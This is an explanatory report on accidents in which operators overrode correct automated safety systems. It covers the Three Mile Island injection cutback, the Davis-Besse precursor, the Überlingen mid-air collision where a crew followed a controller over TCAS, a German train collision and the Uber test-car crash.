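# Disasters caused by operators overriding correct automated safety systems

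## What it means to override a safety system that is right

On 14 February 2022, a train driver south of Munich passed a stop signal at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station, and the train's protection system braked it to a halt. The driver cancelled the automatic stop and drove on into a section of track occupied by another passenger train. The collision killed one person and injured 57 (Federal Authority for Railway Accident Investigation, *Train collision at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station on 14/02/2022*, 2025).

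Comparable accidents have happened in nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants, hospitals and the testing of self-driving cars. In this report, a safety system is equipment that detects a dangerous condition and acts, blocks an action or warns, without waiting for a human decision. The operator is the person in charge of the equipment at the time, such as a pilot, a reactor operator, a train driver or a nurse. An override is any human act that keeps a safety system from having its effect. The term does not imply blame, because while some overrides are reckless, others are sensible and a few are part of the job.

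### How a safety system works

Most safety systems measure something and respond when the measurement crosses a limit. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, monitors the reactor and automatically starts actions to prevent an unsafe condition when it senses an abnormal one (*protection system*, 2014, in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary). The best known of these actions is the scram, which rapidly shuts down the reactor by inserting its control rods. Operators can also start these actions by hand.

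Engineers set automatic safety systems to act before the real danger point. Under the US nuclear regulator's definition of *Limiting safety system settings*, automatic action must correct the abnormal situation before the plant exceeds its safety limit. A system that works perfectly therefore acts while the plant is still sound, and an operator who checks just after an automatic stop may well see nothing wrong.

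Some safety systems respond by acting directly on the machine, for example by braking a train. Others, called interlocks, make an action impossible until a safety condition is met. In the usual electrical interlock, as described in the safety code of the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC, 2023), sensors and logic detect the dangerous condition, and a final element, such as a switch that cuts the power, puts the equipment into a safe state. An interlock can also be purely mechanical. In a trapped-key design, the key to a hazardous area stays locked in the power switch until somebody turns the power off.

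Other systems only warn, so a person has to act on the warning to complete the protection. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit alerts, *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), ranks them by how quickly the crew must respond. A "warning" needs immediate awareness and an immediate response, a "caution" needs immediate awareness but allows more time to respond, and an "advisory" may need no response. The "warning" group includes terrain warnings and the collision-avoidance computer's instructions to climb or descend, which are called resolution advisories.

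### Why designers leave a way round it

The main reason to let operators override a safety system is that it can be wrong. Sensors fail, and a machine that acts on a false reading can create the danger it should prevent. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, a review of 325 industrial accidents up to the end of 2012, contains several examples. At an ammonia plant in 1997, an electrical fault produced a false signal that a compressor had stopped. The signal closed the valve through which liquid ammonia left a gas-cleaning vessel, the vessel filled up, and the escaping ammonia poisoned workers nearby. At another chemical plant, in 2005, a badly calibrated pressure gauge caused a valve to close, and 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped in ten minutes. A second gauge was measuring the same pressure, but the plant had no way to compare the two readings.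 These failures occurred in ordinary process controls rather than dedicated safety systems, but a safety system that relied on the same signals would also have received false information.

Testing can also require disabling a protection. A technician who checks a pressure sensor on a running plant may have to feed it a dangerously high reading, which will shut the plant down unless someone first disconnects the response. A system that stops a pump whenever the flow is too low would also prevent the pump from starting. Instrumentation Tools, a trade site for control engineers, lists start-up, testing and maintenance as the ordinary reasons for disabling a protection, and says the plant needs a procedure to make sure that someone restores it afterwards.

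Operators also need overrides for situations that the designers did not foresee or could not build into the logic. An aircraft may have to land with an unusual flap setting, for instance, which would set off an alert about its configuration. The FAA advises manufacturers to let the crew inhibit such an alert in advance, and to show an unmistakable sign in the cockpit while it is inhibited. It also wants crews to be able to silence a faulty alert that interferes with flying, but it treats the control as a hazard too, and asks designers to put it where nobody can operate it by accident or "by habitual, reflexive action".

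The French Ministry of Ecology makes a broader case for keeping people in charge, arguing that operators can detect dangers that no current or future controller could. Past accidents can't establish what future controllers will miss, but the review offers some support for the claim about existing ones. At a cosmetics plant in 2012, leaking gas saturated the detectors, a defective electronic card treated their off-scale signal as a sensor fault, and no alarm sounded. An operator noticed the leak and alerted the driver of the delivery truck, who closed the valve on the tank.

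### Four forms of override

An operator can override a safety system by stopping its response to a danger after that response has begun. The driver at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn did this, and so did the operators who cut back the emergency cooling at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Operators can override a system that only issues instructions by ignoring them. In 2002, over the German town of Überlingen, the collision-avoidance computer of a Tupolev airliner issued an instruction to climb while the crew was descending on a controller's order. The crew kept descending and ignored a further instruction to climb faster, the aviation journalist David Learmount reported. The crew of the other aircraft obeyed its own instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided.

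Dismissing a warning is a less conspicuous act. A warning points to a danger but often leaves the person to decide what to do, so a doctor can click past a drug alert in a hospital's prescribing software. A high volume of warnings encourages people to dismiss them. The French Ministry of Ecology cites North American industry figures showing that chemical plants averaged 1,500 control-room alarms a day, compared with a recommended 150 to 300.

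An operator who fails to react to a warning may never have received it, and in that case has not overridden anything. In the French review, errors by control-room staff were a direct cause of 173 accidents, and most of these errors were late or missing reactions. About half of the 173 accidents involved a problem of perception, and in nearly 80% of those the staff lacked the readings they needed to understand the situation. The words "the operator did not respond" in an accident summary are therefore not enough to establish whether there was an override.

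The remaining form is the bypass, an override made in advance that leaves the system unable to act when it is needed. According to Instrumentation Tools, a bypass under the main safety standard for the process industries blocks the system's logic and holds the valve or other final device in its normal position, while measurements and alarms continue to reach the operator. Engineers also call this defeating, disabling, forcing, inhibiting or muting a system. Unlike in the other forms, the person who makes a bypass is not looking at an alarm, because the danger does not exist yet, and they may be nowhere near when it comes. When a test car of the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off because Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their own driving software was in control.

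### The four possible outcomes

A safety system can be right or wrong, and people can obey it or override it. "Wrong" here includes responding when there is no danger and choosing a harmful response. (A system that stays silent in real danger is also wrong, but then there is nothing to override, and people have to supply the missing action themselves.)

| | People obey the system | People override the system |
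|---|---|---|
| The system is right | The danger passes, perhaps at the cost of a delay | The protection disappears, and the danger may run its course |
| The system is wrong | The error takes effect, as in the 1997 ammonia leak | The operator corrects the error |

The disasters examined here belong in the upper right cell, where the system is right and the operator overrides it. The other cells matter because operators must decide whether to override without knowing for certain whether the system is right. A person who has silenced a hundred pointless alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be pointless too. Whether overriding is better on the whole depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

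### Three senses of "correct"

Calling a safety system right can mean that it worked as its designers specified, that it responded appropriately to a real danger, or that leaving it alone would have prevented the harm.

The FAA distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert comes from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is "functioning as designed", but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the particular condition. Someone who ignores a nuisance alert therefore overrides a system that meets its specification but is wrong about the actual situation.

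A safety system's response to a real hazard can also be useless. Emergency brakes may come on for a real obstacle when it is already too late to stop. The harm may also have another cause. Suppose a pilot dismisses a genuine low-fuel warning and loses the aircraft to a bird strike five minutes later. The warning met its specification and the fuel was low, but dismissing the warning did not contribute to the crash.

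For this reason, an override can be the cause of a disaster only in the last sense. That sense requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if people had let the safety system act. European railway investigators use the same test. *Causal Factor*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines the term as any action, omission, event or condition that "if corrected, eliminated, or avoided would have prevented the occurrence, in all likelihood". ERA's *Contributing Factor* covers anything that made the event more likely, earlier or more severe, but whose removal would not have prevented it.

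An accident can have several causes by this test. The German investigators classed both the passing of the signal at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn and the decision to drive on as causal factors. The protection system there was correct in all three senses. It worked properly, the line ahead was occupied, and the investigators concluded that following the rules after the automatic stop would have exposed the driver's mistake in time. That conclusion depends partly on people, because the rules required the driver to call the signaller before moving. An automatic stop gives people time to act, so judging whether it would have prevented an accident requires a reasonable guess about how they would have used that time.

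### Where a counterfactual comes from

Simulation is the most direct source of evidence for what would have happened if the operators had obeyed the system. After the Überlingen collision, specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran three simulations of the collision-avoidance equipment, using three sources of data and two analysis tools. From these, the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, found that the equipment had issued its instructions as designed, and that the first instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. Only the second finding shows what difference the disobedience made, because the first covers only whether the equipment met its specification.

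Volvo simulated how its disabled braking system would have responded in the Uber crash. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that Volvo varied the pedestrian's walking speed and angle in 20 ways. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three, whereas the real car was travelling at about 39 mph just before impact. This is strong evidence, though the model assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo was assessing its own product. The three collisions show why the European definitions are useful. If one of them matched reality, the bypass made the collision far more severe but did not cause it.

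The inputs to a simulation usually come from recorders. The Uber car's logs gave its speed and position and showed that its radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while video supplied the range of her possible movements. Sometimes a reconstruction from such records is nearly enough. If a train's brakes stopped it short of a stationary train, for example, no elaborate model is needed to show that the two would not have collided had the first train stayed where it was. Where the physics is harder, as in a damaged reactor, the records show what people did and when, but what would have happened otherwise has to be calculated.

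Investigators can also look for a similar event in which operators left the safety system alone. If the same valve sticks open at a sister plant and the crew there lets the emergency pumps run, investigators can observe the outcome instead of relying on a modeller's assumptions. But the two plants may have been at different power levels, or one crew may have found the fault sooner, and any such difference could explain the different outcomes. These comparisons work best as a check on a simulation or calculation.

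Even when an accident would clearly have been less serious had operators left the safety system alone, their error is not necessarily its fundamental cause. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island accepted that the accident would have remained a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on early in the accident. But it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause and asked what had confused them.

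## How operators cut back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, the reactor was losing water through a valve that had stuck open. Operators believed it had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

### The reactor and its pressurizer

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurized-water reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. In this type of reactor, pumps circulate water, the coolant, past the metal-clad uranium fuel rods that make up the core. The hot coolant then flows through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. The coolant has to stay liquid because steam removes heat from the fuel much less effectively than water does. High pressure keeps the coolant from boiling. Unit 2 normally operated at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric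 pressure.

A tank called the pressurizer controls this pressure. It holds water with a pocket of steam on top. When the coolant warms up and expands, water rises into the tank and squeezes the steam, which acts as a cushion. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high. If it sticks open, operators can close the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

Operators also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much coolant they had, since no gauge showed the level around the core. This normally works because the only steam in the system is at the top of the pressurizer, so any water in the tank means that everything below it is full. If steam forms anywhere else, the tank can contain water even when the system below it is not full.

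The operators cut back high-pressure injection, an emergency cooling system. When the coolant pressure drops far enough to suggest a leak, its pumps start automatically and force about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor.

### The first five minutes

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the plant at 97% power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, the coolant heated up, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor scrammed eight seconds into the accident, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6% as much as before the shutdown.

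The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, when the pressure had dropped again, but it stuck open. A control-room lamp misled the crew about this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the lamp showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether the valve was actually closed.

A second fault added to the confusion. Emergency feedwater pumps had started, but closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators, which boiled dry in less than two minutes. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

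Meanwhile, the coolant pressure kept falling. The level in the pressurizer also fell at first, but after 48 seconds it began to rise. At about two minutes the injection pumps started automatically, and the level kept rising. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, shut down one pump and throttled the other until the flow was below 100 gallons a minute. Frederick later testified that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive".

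The preliminary chronology in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to plant owners a week after the accident, differs slightly. In it, the crew also stopped the second pump, at about ten and a half minutes, and restarted injection a minute or so later. In both versions, the crew overrode a system that was responding correctly to a real leak.

### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

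The level rose at first because the pumps were adding water faster than the relief valve was releasing it. Once the steam generators had boiled dry, the coolant warmed up again and expanded, which raised the level further.

The third effect, boiling, was the dangerous one. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. Coolant at 584°F (307°C) stays liquid at the reactor's normal pressure, but about six minutes into the accident the pressure had dropped to around 1,350 psi, low enough for water to boil at roughly that temperature. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles forming in the reactor and its pipes pushed water into the pressurizer, where the open valve at the top was letting steam and water escape.

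The level gauge was probably accurate, then. The pressurizer really was filling up, partly with water that should have been around the core.

Cutting injection made the misleading signal stronger. With less water coming in to hold up the pressure, more coolant turned to steam and the level stayed high. The crew took this as further evidence of too much water and began draining coolant through another line, the let-down system.

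### The fear of "going solid"

Operators call a reactor system "solid" when water fills all of it, including the pressurizer, and no steam cushion remains. Water barely compresses, so in a solid system a little extra water or a small rise in temperature can raise the pressure sharply. That makes the pressure harder to control and might damage the equipment. The crew had learned in training to prevent this, and it seemed about to happen because the injection system was adding 1,000 gallons a minute while the pressurizer filled.

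*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, a former shift supervisor at another Babcock & Wilcox plant, shows most clearly how much weight the training gave to this danger. Derivan writes that operators who failed to control injection by the manufacturer's rules would fail its certification exam. The rules suited a leak from a part of the system that holds water. In such a leak, pressure and pressurizer level fall together, and a recovering level is a reasonable sign that injection has replaced the lost water.

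A leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer is different because the pressure falls while the level rises. Derivan argues that the manufacturer had never correctly analysed this case, so its simulator training prepared crews for the wrong response. Derivan, whose own crew had also stopped injection, has a stake in this argument. But the President's Commission also found that the Three Mile Island crew had acted on their conditioning about the pressurizer level, and the manufacturer's internal memos support the point about training.

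A competent crew can override a correct safety system without meaning to take a risk. Operators judge an automatic action against their own understanding of the plant, and if that understanding is wrong, the correct action looks like a malfunction or a response to a problem that no longer exists. The crew at Three Mile Island did not think they had a leak, so they did not realize they were giving up protection against one and believed they were protecting the reactor from its pumps.

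### Signs of a leak that the crew missed

Other readings could have alerted the operators to their mistake. The clearest sign was that pressure fell while coolant temperature held steady after injection had begun, which points to a leak. The control room displayed both readings, but the operators would have had to work out for themselves that together they meant the coolant was boiling, because, as the President's Commission noted, nothing indicated this directly.

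The pipe below the relief valve was also hot. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, which made a hot pipe look normal. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen readings of about 198°F in ordinary operation. He remembered the temperature that morning as around 230°F and put it down to heat left over from the relief valve's brief opening at the start.

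Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew did not connect either sign with a leak from the pressurizer. George Kunder, a technical manager who arrived at about 4:45 a.m., told the Commission that he had never seen a high pressurizer level with low pressure.

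The alarms did little to help. More than 100 went off in the early stages, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The plant's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem.

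The written procedures also had gaps. The one for a stuck-open relief valve did not explain that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

### The damage and the counterfactual

At 5:14 a.m. the operators shut down two of the four coolant pumps, which were shaking, and 27 minutes later they stopped the other two, ending the forced flow through the core. By about 6:15 the water had dropped below the top of the fuel. At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, the crew closed the block valve and stopped the leak. Who suggested closing it is still disputed. The crew did not resume injecting water at a high rate for almost another hour, and then did so for only 18 minutes.

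The uncovered fuel rods overheated, and their zirconium cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. Some of this hydrogen burned or exploded inside the containment building that afternoon. In 1979, before anyone could inspect the core, the President's Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods and that temperatures may have passed 4,000°F (2,200°C) in the upper 30 to 40% of the core. Analysts then disagreed about whether any fuel had become liquid. Later inspections showed that about half of the core had melted.

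The containment building held back nearly all of the dangerous radioactive material. The Commission expected either no additional cancer deaths or too few to detect, and concluded that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, but the unit never ran again.

The Commission found that unthrottled injection would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open, and a rough calculation supports this. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons through the relief valve and the let-down line, including water the operators drained deliberately. That is an average of 320 gallons a minute, and full injection would have supplied about three times as much. The comparison is imperfect because the system would have leaked faster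 at higher pressure, but the margin is wide.

The crew could also have prevented the damage by closing the block valve early, but they would have had to work out what was wrong first, whereas the injection would have kept running if they had left it alone.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Another crew had made the same mistake 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, the plant lost its feedwater. The relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the crew stopped the injection pumps. Derivan, who was in charge of the shift, recalls that five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it, and that nobody objected.

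Davis-Besse escaped serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power, which left much less heat to remove, and because the crew worked out what had happened and closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Both crews stopped injection, so the comparison can't confirm what full injection would have achieved at Three Mile Island. It does show that more than one crew made this mistake, and that an override that is harmless at low power can be ruinous at high power.

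On 1 November 1977 Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo pointing out that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the pressurizer level recovered, without regard to the pressure. Kelly suggested that operators might need guidelines. A colleague named Walters talked to the training department and replied nine days later that the crew had responded correctly considering their training. Walters assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak, but at Davis-Besse they had moved in opposite directions.

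Derivan treats the reply as proof that the manufacturer was training crews to act as they did. The evidence for this is strong because Walters wrote well before the Three Mile Island accident and so could not have been trying to explain it.

In early 1978 a senior engineer at the company gave a more forceful warning in a memo. The engineer wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, the core would quite possibly, "perhaps probably", have lost its water cover, and the fuel might have been damaged. The memo also proposed that operators stop injection only when the coolant was safely below its boiling point and the pressurizer level was at least normal. Under that rule the crew at Three Mile Island would have had to leave the pumps running. The company sent no new instructions to its customers in the 13 months before the accident.

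Warnings from outside Babcock & Wilcox had no more effect. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of error, but the agency did not alert the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and the company took nine months to answer. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants, and it had not told its customers.

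The President's Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems but nobody made sure that the results reached the control rooms. It also found that the industry had concentrated on equipment and on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which only automatic systems could handle in time. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, testified that under the prevailing mindset the operator was "a force for good". Safety analysts left operators out of their calculations and thought this cautious, since operators could supposedly only improve the outcome. The calculations therefore did not account for an operator turning off the emergency cooling.

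### Rules for stopping injection

Eight days after the accident, the NRC told owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. Once low pressure had started high-pressure injection, it had to stay on until the plant met one of two conditions:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps, a separate part of the emergency cooling, were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
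- High-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the coolant in all the main pipes was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If the crew stopped injection under the second condition and the 50°F margin then disappeared, they had to restart injection. The margin addressed the error at Three Mile Island because coolant well below its boiling point is not turning into steam, so the pressurizer level is again a reasonable guide to the amount of water. The agency also told plants not to let operators rely on that level alone.

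The absolute ban on overrides lasted just over two weeks. On 21 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) allowed operators to override a safety system if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe, such as by threatening the reactor vessel. Injection can threaten the vessel because it sends cold water into hot steel under high pressure, and steel cracks more easily when it is cold. The fear of too much injection therefore had some basis, but the crew were wrong to act on it when the system was leaking and close to boiling.

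Some plants from another manufacturer, Westinghouse, had a related weakness in their automatic equipment. Injection started automatically only if the pressure and the pressurizer level were both low, so in a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, where the level stays high, the pumps might never have started. In *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), the NRC told these plants to change the settings so that low pressure alone would start injection. The designers had made the same assumption about level as the operators, so automation would not have protected against it.

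According to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979 to Discuss Responses* (1979), the agency, the three reactor manufacturers and representatives of the plant owners agreed that the criteria did not need an arbitrary waiting period such as 20 minutes. They wanted one simple rule for all pressurized-water reactors, which operators could easily check and which would not mislead them about the amount of coolant or how close it was to boiling, but they did not settle on the rule at that meeting.

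The advice on the main coolant pumps changed even more. In April the agency told plants to keep some of them running after injection started, because stopping them had contributed to the damage at Three Mile Island. Further analysis showed that with certain small leaks, running the pumps would push more water out of the break, which would make matters worse if the pumps later stopped. New bulletins then required operators to stop all the pumps immediately. Even after months of study, experts were still correcting their understanding of how a small leak develops, and participants at the October meeting agreed that the new requirement was too restrictive.

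### Procedures that start from symptoms

A better rule for injection dealt with one mistake, but the emergency procedures had a more general weakness, because operators had to identify the accident before they could find the right instructions. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes the older approach as a set of procedures for single initiating events that the plant's designers had analysed in advance. A crew that misidentified the event could follow the wrong procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, points out that even a correct diagnosis was of limited use if the equipment named in the procedure was broken or unavailable.

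After the accident, the NRC made better emergency procedures part of its action plan and commissioned guidance on how to write them, *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (Morgenstern, Clausen et al., 1981). The industry moved towards symptom-based procedures, which start from conditions that operators can measure, such as the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point, and direct the crew to restore whichever condition has gone wrong. The crew can begin to respond before diagnosing the cause. If the coolant is at its boiling point, for example, they add water whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or an unforeseen fault.

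## How the Überlingen crew came to follow the controller and not the collision warning

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode the emergency cooling because they misread the plant's condition. The Tupolev's pilots over Überlingen, by contrast, had opposite orders from a controller and the collision warning system, and no clear rule for choosing between them.

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last protection in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It works without ground equipment by sending radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. The direction of the reply gives the other aircraft's bearing, the delay gives its distance, and the reply contains its altitude. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the Überlingen accident, the system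 covers up to 40 nautical miles (74 km) ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below.

The computer then estimates how long it will take the two aircraft to reach their closest point. Above 20,000 feet it issues two kinds of alert:

- A traffic advisory comes about 48 seconds before the closest point. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise and the other crew would not know what they were doing.
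- A resolution advisory comes at about 35 seconds if the aircraft are still going to pass too close. The crew should follow it at once without asking the controller.

When the resolution advisories came at Überlingen, the aircraft were 13.2 km apart and closing at about 365 metres a second, which left about 36 seconds before they would collide.

The two computers coordinate their advisories by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The lower aircraft normally descends, to keep the flight paths from crossing. The designers assumed that each pilot would start the manoeuvre within five seconds and build up to 1,500 feet a minute. If that is not enough, the computer can call for 2,500 feet a minute or, under certain conditions, reverse the direction.

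### Why opposing an advisory is worse than having no system

Suppose that aircraft A and B are at the same altitude and will reach the same point in 35 seconds. A's crew receives an advisory to climb and B's crew an advisory to descend. A crew that takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute for the remaining 30 seconds will move 750 feet. (The real figure is slightly lower, because an aircraft needs a few seconds to reach that rate.)

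| Situation | Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their advisories | Climbs 750 feet | Descends 750 feet | 1,500 feet |
| A's crew ignores its advisory | Stays level | Descends 750 feet | 750 feet |
| Neither aircraft has TCAS, and a controller orders A to descend | Descends 750 feet | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Both have TCAS, but A's crew obeys the controller | Descends 750 feet | Descends 750 feet | None |

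The controller's order to descend would have been enough if the aircraft had not carried TCAS. But the Boeing's crew was already following a TCAS advisory to descend, which assumed that the Tupolev would climb, so the order removed all the separation that the two advisories would have created. A crew that ignores its advisory and stays level gives up half of that separation, while a crew that manoeuvres the opposite way can lose all of it.

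The real collision was close to the case in the last row. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) concluded that the controller's order would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed roughly that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

### The last minute

The Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The Boeing 757, a DHL cargo aircraft, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with only its two pilots aboard. Both were at 36,000 feet on a dark, clear night, and their paths crossed at a right angle. They were over Germany, which had delegated control of that airspace to the Swiss control centre in Zurich.

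The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision. At 21:34:36, less than a minute before impact, the commander reported seeing it outside and pointed out that the display showed no difference in altitude.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an order to the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
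| 21:34:56 | The order ends and the Tupolev's crew starts to descend. At the same moment they receive an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew receives one to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order. |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's crew receives an advisory to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear it. |
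| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's crew receives an advisory to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people aboard die. |

The commander was flying the Tupolev from the left seat while the airline's chief pilot supervised him as instructor from the right. The BFU considered the instructor to be the pilot in command. A co-pilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them.

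Three seconds after the advisory to climb, the co-pilot told the others, "It says climb." The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the co-pilot asked, "Descend?" The commander then pulled back on the control column for a few seconds, which stopped the descent from steepening. The BFU thought that he was only steadying the descent, though this could also have been a late response to the advisory. The controller's second order ended the discussion, and the commander pushed the column forward again. Only the co-pilot remarked on the later advisory to climb faster.

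The BFU offered three possible reasons for the instructor's decision and could not choose between them. The instructor may have had great confidence in controllers, may have doubted that an advisory justified departing from a controller's order, or may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. Someone who did not know this could easily have thought it safe to descend, because the controller gave the other aircraft's altitude as 36,000 feet and it seemed to be staying there.

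It also mattered that the controller's instruction came first. The crew had been watching the Boeing approach and expected to have to avoid it, and the instruction seemed to give them a way to do so. They were already acting on it when the TCAS advisory came, so following the advisory would have meant reversing a decision. The BFU assumed that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

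The crew could not tell by looking outside whether to climb or descend. At night and at that altitude, pilots have no reference for judging another aircraft's height or course, and an aircraft closing at that speed appears to grow quickly only in the last few seconds. The controller also said the Boeing was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, so the instructor probably searched the wrong part of the sky.

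The Boeing's captain reached the required rate of descent in about 12 seconds, although the co-pilot was still returning from the lavatory. The captain could have heard the controller's order to the Tupolev, but the advisory sounded during the last second of that order and required immediate action. The BFU found that the Boeing's crew had responded correctly, but following the advisory could not protect them once the Tupolev was descending too.

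### What the controller could not see

The controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone because a second controller had gone to rest at about 21:15, as was usual on quiet nights. When a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport, the controller had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar screens set to different scales. Seven attempts to telephone Friedrichshafen failed because of a fault in the backup telephone system.

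Technicians reorganising the control sectors that night had switched the radar to a reduced mode. This disabled a visual alert that would have warned of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller did not realise that it was unavailable. The accident therefore also involved a bypassed safety system, which the technicians had disabled for reasons unrelated to the two aircraft.

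The technicians had also disconnected the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an alert on their own equipment at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to call Zurich, without success. An audible alarm went off in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

The controller noticed the conflict too late to maintain the required separation, which would have taken an order at 21:33:49, a minute earlier. The controller's order for the Tupolev to descend could still have prevented a collision, and when the plane started down, the controller considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

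The controller had almost no way of knowing that the order contradicted an advisory. TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground. The radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew had to report the manoeuvre by radio and did so as soon as the frequency was free, but a call from the Airbus drowned out part of the message.

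The BFU found that the air traffic company's risk specialists could not assess the maintenance work because they did not know about it. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for Eurocontrol, Johnson (2004) criticised the BFU for saying little about how to assess the risks of such work beforehand. Johnson also found that the Swiss organisations had missed opportunities to learn from two earlier near misses.

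### Manuals that supported both orders

The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a visual watch and correctly carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Yet it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. When the controller ordered a descent and TCAS issued an advisory to climb, the crew could not comply with both parts of the manual.

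The Tupolev crew broke an explicit rule in their manual, but the rest of the manual undermined it. Two accounts make the crew's instructions sound more consistent than they were. Flight International reported that the manual, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance all gave controllers precedence, and the FAA describes each crew as following the procedures it had learned.

The manufacturer's guide had a similar flaw. It described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance, unless they invoked their emergency authority. "Backup" can mean a last defence against a controller's mistakes, which a pilot might need even while in contact with the controller. But it can also mean a spare for when no controller is available, and a pilot who read it that way would see no need for TCAS while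 in contact with one.

The FAA traces the ambiguity to planning documents such as a 1978 concept for an earlier collision-avoidance system, which was to be a backup and not interfere with air traffic control. But at a congressional hearing in 1992, the US Air Line Pilots Association asked for a system of last resort that pilots would have to obey. Early guidance also suggested that an advisory would typically move an aircraft only 300 to 500 feet, so a conflict with a controller's instructions may have seemed a minor problem.

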